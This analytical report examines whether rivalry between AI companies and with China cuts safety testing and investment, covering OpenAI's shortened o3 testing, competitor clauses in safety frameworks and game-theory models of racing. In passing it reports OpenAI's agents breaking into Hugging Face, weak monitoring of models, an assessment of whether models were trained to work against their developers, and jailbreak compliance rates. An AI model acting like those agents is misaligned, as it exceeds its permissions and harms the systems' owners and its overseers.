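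Ignorance of the dangers probably doesn't explain the choice, since many players already knew about them and still deployed. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and staff of AI companies played four of those games.

But the game encourages this, because its designers gave the teams victory conditions and made companies race ahead unless governments intervened. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited might not get another turn in which to benefit. Also, the evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account shows how informed people can talk about safety and neglect it in the same game, but it can't show how often real companies do so.

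### From players to companies

Companies do resemble the online players in one respect, since some of their safety frameworks allow them to relax precautions if a rival does. Copying is therefore the experimental result most likely to apply to companies, though they may never use that permission. The effect of falling behind is less certain even among the players, so it doesn't help much in predicting what a company will do.

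The experiment leaves out most of what makes a company's decision difficult. A participant could earn a bonus of at most £5, would never knowingly meet the opponent again and could harm nobody else. A company's managers may have billions of dollars at stake, which could make them more cautious or more tempted. The participants also had no safety staff to object, no customers willing to pay for a safer product and no regulator to punish them. Each of these could weaken a company's temptation to copy a careless rival.

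Participants also had to choose between safety and speed, while a company can pay for more of both, so its decisions are hard to classify as simply Safe or Unsafe. The game assumes that precautions slow a player by a third, but some safety work, such as monitoring, may delay a company very little.

The most important omission is a group without a rival. Unsafe play earned more points in every round, so some participants might have chosen it even without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk and kept the competition the same, so their data cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. One new group could play the same rounds alone, with a prize for reaching a set number of steps, and another could face an opponent who always plays Safe. Comparing both with the original participants would show how much people cut safety because they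 have a rival, and how much because that rival is careless.

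## Have rival companies shortened testing and weakened commitments?

Employees, testers and executives have blamed competition for several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The clearest evidence is in the companies' safety frameworks, where OpenAI added an exception that applies if rivals are careless and Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI also gave outsiders much less time to test o3 than GPT-4, though most of the people who attribute this to competition are unnamed. It is less clear that competition explains why OpenAI's best-known safety team never received the computing power the company had promised.

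### Testing OpenAI's o3

In April 2025, the journalist Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety tests. Her article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), drew on eight people familiar with the tests. OpenAI hoped to release o3, a model for complex reasoning tasks, as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their checks, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

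OpenAI replied that its tests took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Comparing six months for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3 overstates the change, because some o3 testers had longer. *Safety Versus Profits*, Swan's commentary on the AI race, says METR had three weeks with o3 and a related model, o4-mini. That is about a ninth of the time for GPT-4. METR warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Automation can repeat a known test much faster, but it may not speed up the search for unknown dangers as much.

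OpenAI also seems to have left out an expensive kind of test. It had promised to check for misuse by building special versions of its models, such as one trained on virology data to see whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. Criddle reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The safety report for o3-mini gave one such result for GPT-4o but none for newer models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. These tests require outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. Efficiency can explain shorter tests, but not why a company doesn't run them on its best models. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was confident in its methods.

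Another complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models and kept improving them before release. Overlapping testing and development saves time, but the tests may miss later changes. OpenAI said the versions it tested were "basically identical" to the ones it released.

It is harder to tell whether rivals caused the hurry. One person testing o3 said that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because there was more demand for it. A company without competitors would also want to meet demand, although it could wait longer without losing customers.

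OpenAI's explanation is partly technical. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework it revised days after Criddle's article, says that new reasoning methods allow the company to improve models with less training and so release them more often. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with this faster schedule. But a company using these methods can still choose when to release each improvement, and a close rival gives it a reason to release sooner.

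The eight people's accounts are also selective, because testers who thought they had enough time had little reason to contact a journalist. OpenAI agreed that testing took less time, but testers know their own deadlines better than they know why managers set them. The accounts also don't show how OpenAI's total safety spending changed, since automated tests cost money to build.

In 2024, an unnamed source made a similar complaint about GPT-4o, saying that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. This suggests that OpenAI treated the launch date as fixed, but not that it chose the date because of a rival.

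Other developers published their safety reports late or not at all. Swan notes that Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 3. In a race, one would expect several companies to cut corners at the same time. But a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late.

### Testing in 2026

No frontier developer appears to have published how many days outsiders had to test its 2026 models, so the comparison between GPT-4 and o3 cannot be extended to those models. The Future of Life Institute's survey offered companies only broad ranges.

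In the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the employees' messages.

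The executives' reason was the release schedule, which they may have set with rivals in mind. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said OpenAI's security was typical of a lab "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he was judging from outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was committed to safety, had slowed some development and needed to improve its security faster.

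David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned in 2026 and wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches in his three and a half years at the company, according to The Business Times' *Time for trial and error is over*. OpenAI therefore launched a model at least every three and a half months on average. If it had tested each one for six months, it would have been testing nearly two at once, on average.

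Robinson also criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. A company that expects to learn mostly from real use has a reason to keep tests short even without a rival. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a slower process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before its public release. OpenAI said its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and traced many of them to the Hugging Face break-in. Its main competitors hadn't changed, so competition alone doesn't determine how long it tests a model.

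Apollo, another outside assessor, also has more time than METR had with o3. Its four-month assessment covers whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour, as Mowshowitz reports on thezvi. Because Apollo is studying training and internal use, its longer schedule doesn't show that outsiders have more time before a release.

### The 20 percent pledge

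In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI called the team its chief research bet but expected other teams to contribute, so it is unclear whether the team itself was promised the whole amount.

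The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All said the team had never received close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers had also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

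One of the sources said that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. The next table shows three ways to calculate it that the source mentioned, using a hypothetical total of 100,000 chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
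| 1% or 2% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1,000 or 2,000 | 17,000 or 14,000 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 without breaking its promise, so the low share alone doesn't prove that the company had broken it by May 2024. The rejected requests are better evidence of the company's priorities, because managers repeatedly chose not to give the team more chips.

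When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Competition could explain why OpenAI put products first, since they bring in revenue and keep customers. But Kahn doesn't report that Leike or the other sources blamed a rival.

Internal politics may have mattered more. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems worsened after that. Sutskever never came back to work, and he was the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its share of the chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would make the dispute a less important cause.

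Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They planned to focus much more on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. OpenAI could have followed this plan without cutting its total safety spending. Commercial pressure would tend to favour the tests, because they help the company release its current model, while research on superintelligence may take years to be useful.

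In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) reproduces his post but describes the commitment as "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum.

Altman presented this as the promise of the previous July, but it differed in two ways. The original covered research on controlling superintelligent AI, whereas "safety efforts" could include tests of current products or measures against abusive users. The original also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a limit Altman left out. If he meant a fifth of all the company's computing power, he was promising more than before, but many more activities could count towards the total. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would let anyone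 check either version.

The number of people working on long-term safety also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of AGI remained. He said people had been "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products. His estimate excludes other safety staff, and a team can shrink through resignations even if managers want to keep it. If people leave because they think a company is racing, rivalry can reduce safety work even if no one cuts the budget.

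### Rules that refer to rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice create a known biological weapon. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also require safeguards during development. But if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

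OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the exception is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If 98 out of 100 would-be attackers switched to a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards would stop only two. The safeguards may still be worth having, since two attacks could do enormous harm, but they would be less valuable than if OpenAI had the only model that could help attackers.

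The danger is that every developer could reason the same way. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, but the rule that it must be more protective than its rival only requires it to be slightly safer than a careless one. The condition on overall risk is stricter, although OpenAI itself assesses whether it meets that condition.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke this exception. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the risk that other developers' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the exception's conditions don't apply to this judgment. The group could therefore recommend a release with weaker safeguards because of a rival's model, without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements.

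OpenAI's exception concerns how strong the safeguards must be and doesn't remove the need for them. Some accounts make it sound broader. Swan, for example, writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk rating if a rival had released a similar one.

OpenAI weakened another commitment in the same revision by removing persuasion from the risks the framework covers. The company said persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle it through usage rules and investigations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and suggested that OpenAI might be "simply focused on chasing revenues". An unnamed AI safety researcher from outside the company found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Even if Etzioni is right about the motive, the change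 may not have been a response to rivals, since a company can pursue revenue without them.

Competition played a more explicit part in Anthropic's decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety framework, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". One Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

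In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says the change means Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. This resembles OpenAI's exception, but OpenAI changed how strong its safeguards must be, while Anthropic changed when it would stop.

The executive's statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess about motives. But it also gave Anthropic a convenient excuse for a decision it might have wanted to make anyway, since pausing alone would have been expensive for a fast-growing company even if its closest competitor had been a year behind.

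People also disagree about how much changed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the earlier policy had presented the pause as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a "massive" change. The participant added that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had always intended one. If Anthropic never meant to pause alone, the revision may only have clarified its position. Otherwise, competition probably changed what the company was willing to promise.

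Competition may also have helped the frameworks spread. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported in a review of its policy that the policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks, and that California and New York had since written the idea into law. Companies can therefore copy a rival's framework and later cite rivals as a reason to weaken their own.

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since February. The contents page of version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists the appendix on competitors. In April the company described the changes in version 3.1 as minor clarifications. It also reported in its list of updates that, within weeks of dropping its promise to pause, it had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its safety roadmap. A weaker commitment doesn't necessarily mean a smaller safety budget, although it may mean less time to use the results of safety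 research.

OpenAI's exception may change. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework in force. Under the new document, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. These legal duties could limit how far it can lower its safeguards to match a rival. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version appears to be public yet.

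### A rumour about Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The company began the attempt after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. OpenAI researchers celebrated the result, which people inside the company saw as a victory in a commercial race.

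If this account is right, an unconfirmed rumour about a rival can redirect a developer's capability work very quickly. The rumour may have made OpenAI afraid of falling behind, but it also suggested that current models could solve the problem, which alone might lead a laboratory to try. The account comes from only one newspaper, and OpenAI might have attempted the problem soon anyway.

The episode also doesn't show that safety research lost anything. The chips could have come from safety teams, another mathematics project or work on new products. To find out, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI's researchers had planned to run on them before the rumour appeared.

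## Does naming China as the rival raise or lower safety investment?

For American politicians and executives, the rival that matters most is often China, not another company. Some of them conclude that the United States cannot risk slowing down for safety. Others want a longer lead over China to leave time for safety work. Critics of both groups think that talk of a race makes everyone less careful. Naming China has given opponents of safety rules one of their main arguments, and concern about China has led to spending on testing Chinese models and on keeping Chinese companies from copying American ones. It is much less clear whether it has changed what American developers spend on making their own models safe.

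### Safety as a cost in the race

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and said winning would help address the risks. The next day he wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

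80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If the lead is six months, a rule that delayed every American model by two months could use up a third of it.

This is an argument against government rules more than against safety spending. Sacks told AI companies that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down without asking for anyone's permission. He added that they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to other American companies, and a rule covering all of them would prevent that. Trump's position therefore affects safety investment mainly by keeping it voluntary.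 Six companies still made commitments by signing the White House accord with him later that month.

### What would safety rules cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's AI lead over China. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

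Alexander starts with the budgets of two non-profits that run similar tests, which he estimates at $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allows $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

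At the time, he estimated that America had ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If rules made training 2 percent more expensive, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so a loss of computing power can be converted into lost time. The next table assumes that every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months.

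| Increase in training costs | Remaining advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The larger increases are conceivable. OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered, so a company that monitored all its work at that rate would be in the third row. Alexander considers the case where his estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules accumulate, which together would double the cost of training.

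The estimate has other weaknesses. The 1 percent figure comes from conversations with unnamed employees, and the tests look cheap partly because Alexander compares their cost with that of an enormous future training run. For a developer spending $1 billion on a model, $25 million would be 2.5 percent, before counting any delay. Alexander also supports the movement and is estimating the cost of its demands.

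The biggest problem is that he treats delay as a monetary cost. A rule that stopped training for four weeks would set the developer back four weeks however many chips it had, which is several times the loss in the first row. The estimate is therefore reasonable for disclosure and routine tests, but it doesn't show that America could pause its most advanced training without losing much of its lead.

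Delaying a model's release may affect the American lead over China differently from delaying its training. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese models trail by only about seven. Much of the difference may come from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have only older models to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

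According to the article, limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up part of America's lead, but probably not all of it. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that distillation advances Chinese companies by about six and a half months, and there is little direct evidence for that estimate. If they could make the same progress without distillation, delays would use up more of the lead.

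Alexander points out that chip sales matter far more than safety rules. Letting China buy advanced American chips could reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the table's conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would mean a loss of 8 to 17 months. Sacks has opposed both safety regulation and strict export controls. Fear of losing to China therefore doesn't fully explain the opposition to safety rules, although Sacks could argue that selling chips abroad strengthens American companies.

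### Using a lead to buy time

Amodei also wants America to stay ahead of China, but he wants to use some of the lead to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would overtake America if America alone slowed down. He expected that if the two countries were about even, both would keep advancing because AI is so valuable economically and militarily.

Amodei favoured strict controls on chip exports, because holding China back would widen America's lead and leave more time for care than moving faster would. He suggested that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make sure its own models were safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

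Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) applies the argument to companies and governments. If Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate them. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and thought tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

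A month later, Amodei called for both tighter export controls and binding rules at home in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries.

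In September he also asked for slower development. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

In Amodei's 2025 example, a quarter of the lead goes to safety. That would be three to six months of a 12- to 24-month lead, but less than eight weeks of the seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates. The limit he set in September is much looser because it would allow developers to use the whole lead.

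A more serious problem is that a lead over China doesn't give Anthropic any more time before OpenAI's next release. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a developer's safety depends on its distance from the next competitor, and American companies' closest competitors are mostly American. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that one law can bind every American company, but no authority can bind both America and China. His plan therefore needs domestic rules as much as chip controls. If the government adopted only the chip controls, American companies could use the extra months to race one another.

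Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any American lead would feel large enough for the country to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Chinese models had consistently scored below American ones on capability tests over the previous year, yet people still described China as catching up or about to win.

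Qian attributes this partly to people treating every Chinese strength as a lead in AI. For example, they cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, even though China lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. If officials continually find new reasons to feel threatened, they may keep widening the US lead without ever using it for safety.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want China held back. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that cheaper Chinese models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip controls would therefore help Anthropic whether or not it used the extra time for safety. However, it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests it will give up some time.

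### Does calling it a race make it worse?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the perception of AI as a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite them in arguing that powerful countries and companies are tempted to see AI as a race and neglect shared dangers that require coordination. On this view, naming a rival draws attention to losing the race and away from what the technology could do to both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues returned to the subject in a 2026 paper on technology actors as power brokers in the US-China "AI race".

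*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how belief in a race could create one. If being first might bring lasting dominance, each country's efforts frighten the other into trying harder, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count its power as they can count missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

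Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end in a rival's victory, a war or humanity's loss of control over AI. They expect a race to weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so the United States could provoke the competition it fears by racing. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries.

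This criticism applies to Anthropic's plan as well as to Trump's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity, which is how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A campaign that doubled both America's lead and its enmity toward China would therefore leave safety unchanged. Anthropic's paper cautions that the word "race" suggests a finish line that doesn't exist, but it also describes the prospect of Chinese leadership as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. That description would increase enmity among readers who believe it.

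One can support export controls without describing China as an adversary. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, thezvi agreed with him about the controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but thought that describing the situation in such adversarial terms would not lead to good outcomes. The controls may still look hostile to Beijing, however politely American officials describe them.

Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Alexander believes most Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence. He says China accepts being one or two years behind for now and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. But Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If Chinese companies are already racing, more careful American language won't stop them.

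Naming China as the rival could also affect safety in China. According to Alexander, people there are also debating whether they can prioritize safety without losing to America. A visible American commitment to safety might help the more cautious side, and American talk of winning might help the other.

Nobody seems to have measured how talk of a race with China affects safety budgets. Public statements would be difficult to use as evidence because politicians may talk more about China when competition intensifies, and the competition could reduce safety spending whatever they say. Researchers could instead give managers the same facts about a model, describe the situation as either a race to beat China or a shared danger, and ask them to divide a budget.

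### A game of racing or pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when two countries would choose to stop racing to superintelligence. They are mainly from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In their model, each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both countries. A country that pauses avoids the risk of losing control of its own AI but is less likely to win.

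Four quantities determine what the countries do:

- the capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the follower;
- the winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome depend less on capability and speed.

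The next table uses the paper's formulas to show what one of two equally capable countries can expect in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

| What the country and its rival do | Losing control costs 1 | Losing control costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

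If the harm from losing control is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. If the harm is 3, neither would break a mutual pause, because racing alone would reduce its payoff from 0.50 to 0.33. But a country that expects the other to race still does better by racing too.

In general, a country pauses alongside a pausing rival if

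C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

It pauses even if the rival races when

C > sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

P is the country's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and s, which is 0.85, is the chance that a racing winner keeps control. B equals (1 − s)/σ and measures how much racing improves a country's odds against a pausing rival.

These conditions produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects from the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table, also calculated from the formulas, shows how harmful a loss of control has to be for each situation to arise.

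| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Preemption | In between | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | Trust, 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

These figures support part of the case for a lead. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 is willing to pause at a much lower cost of disaster, even if the follower keeps racing. But the follower becomes harder to persuade. Two equal countries can agree to pause once C is above 1.6, but a follower that is 0.2 behind won't join until C is above 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

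Subversion resembles Amodei's idea of using part of the lead for caution. If both countries raced with a gap of 0.2, the follower would win 12 percent of the time, and the risk of losing control would be 15 percent. If the leader alone paused, that risk would fall to about 6 percent, but the follower's chance of winning would rise to 38 percent. With a gap of 0.4, the follower would win only 8 percent of the time against a pausing leader. A long lead therefore lets the leader be cautious with much less risk of losing the race, as Amodei argues.

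A smaller winner's advantage, W, also makes a pause easier to reach. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, two equal countries could agree to pause once C exceeded 0.8 instead of 1.6, and both would certainly pause once it exceeded 5.9 instead of 8.9. "Whoever wins AI wins" roughly means that W equals 1. A leader who persuades a country of this makes it more willing to race, while a frightening incident that raises C makes it less willing.

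More uncertainty also favours a pause. If σ doubled to 0.2 in the winner-takes-all race, the two limits for equal countries would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one country always wins, so σ works more like luck. A pause is weaker than a lasting ban, because one of the pausing countries still develops superintelligence, but does so safely.

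The idea that fear of disaster can turn a race into a problem of trust predates this model. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence could cause a war or escape control, America and China would both prefer that nobody built it, and each would race only because it expected the other to.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They cite opinion polls, expert warnings, the safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, so public fear may be rising without making the American government more willing to pause.

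The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. For safety investment, the main limitation is that the countries can only race or pause. Continuing development with a greater focus on safety is closer to the choice a company makes when it sets a budget, but Roussel and colleagues leave that option for later work.

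### Testing China's models or making one's own safe

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models as well as American ones. It found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent, according to Anthropic's account of the results.

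CAISI's work on DeepSeek is safety investment in the sense that it finds out whether a model is dangerous. CAISI can use the results to warn businesses and officials about a risky product, but the work doesn't improve an American model's behaviour. If testers have a fixed budget, testing Chinese models leaves them less time for American ones. Some of the work helps with both, since testers can reuse the same requests and methods on American models.

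Testing a rival's model could even lead an American company to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI has an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if it can show that a rival is careless, and a government report on a poorly protected Chinese model could supply part of the proof. There is no sign that OpenAI has used a CAISI report in this way.

Anthropic uses the DeepSeek result to argue that safety practices in China lag behind those in America. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures show that Chinese developers disclose little, but companies can test models without publishing the results. The gap also doesn't hold for every company, since the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored slightly higher than the American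 company xAI in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

Concern about China can also lead to proposals that would raise safety spending at home. In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for ideas on securing America's lead in AI by recommending that government agencies test both foreign and domestic models for national security risks (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Anthropic presumably found it easier to ask for tests of American models in a plan for beating China than in one about safety alone. The recommendation shows how a company can use rivalry with China to argue for evaluations, but it doesn't show that the government paid for more of them.

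American companies' most visible response to Chinese rivals has been security work. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and use automated filters to detect distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover the hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time before the changes and less than 1 percent afterwards.

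This work takes engineers and computing power, and it counts as security if the definition includes protecting a model's abilities from theft. It also protects the companies' revenue, so they might do it even if they didn't care about safety. Stronger protection for a model's files can stop criminals as well as Chinese spies. But hiding a model's reasoning from competitors doesn't make the model less likely to deceive its own developer, which is a problem that alignment research and monitoring are meant to address.

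## Did the incidents of 2026 move money and staff to safety?

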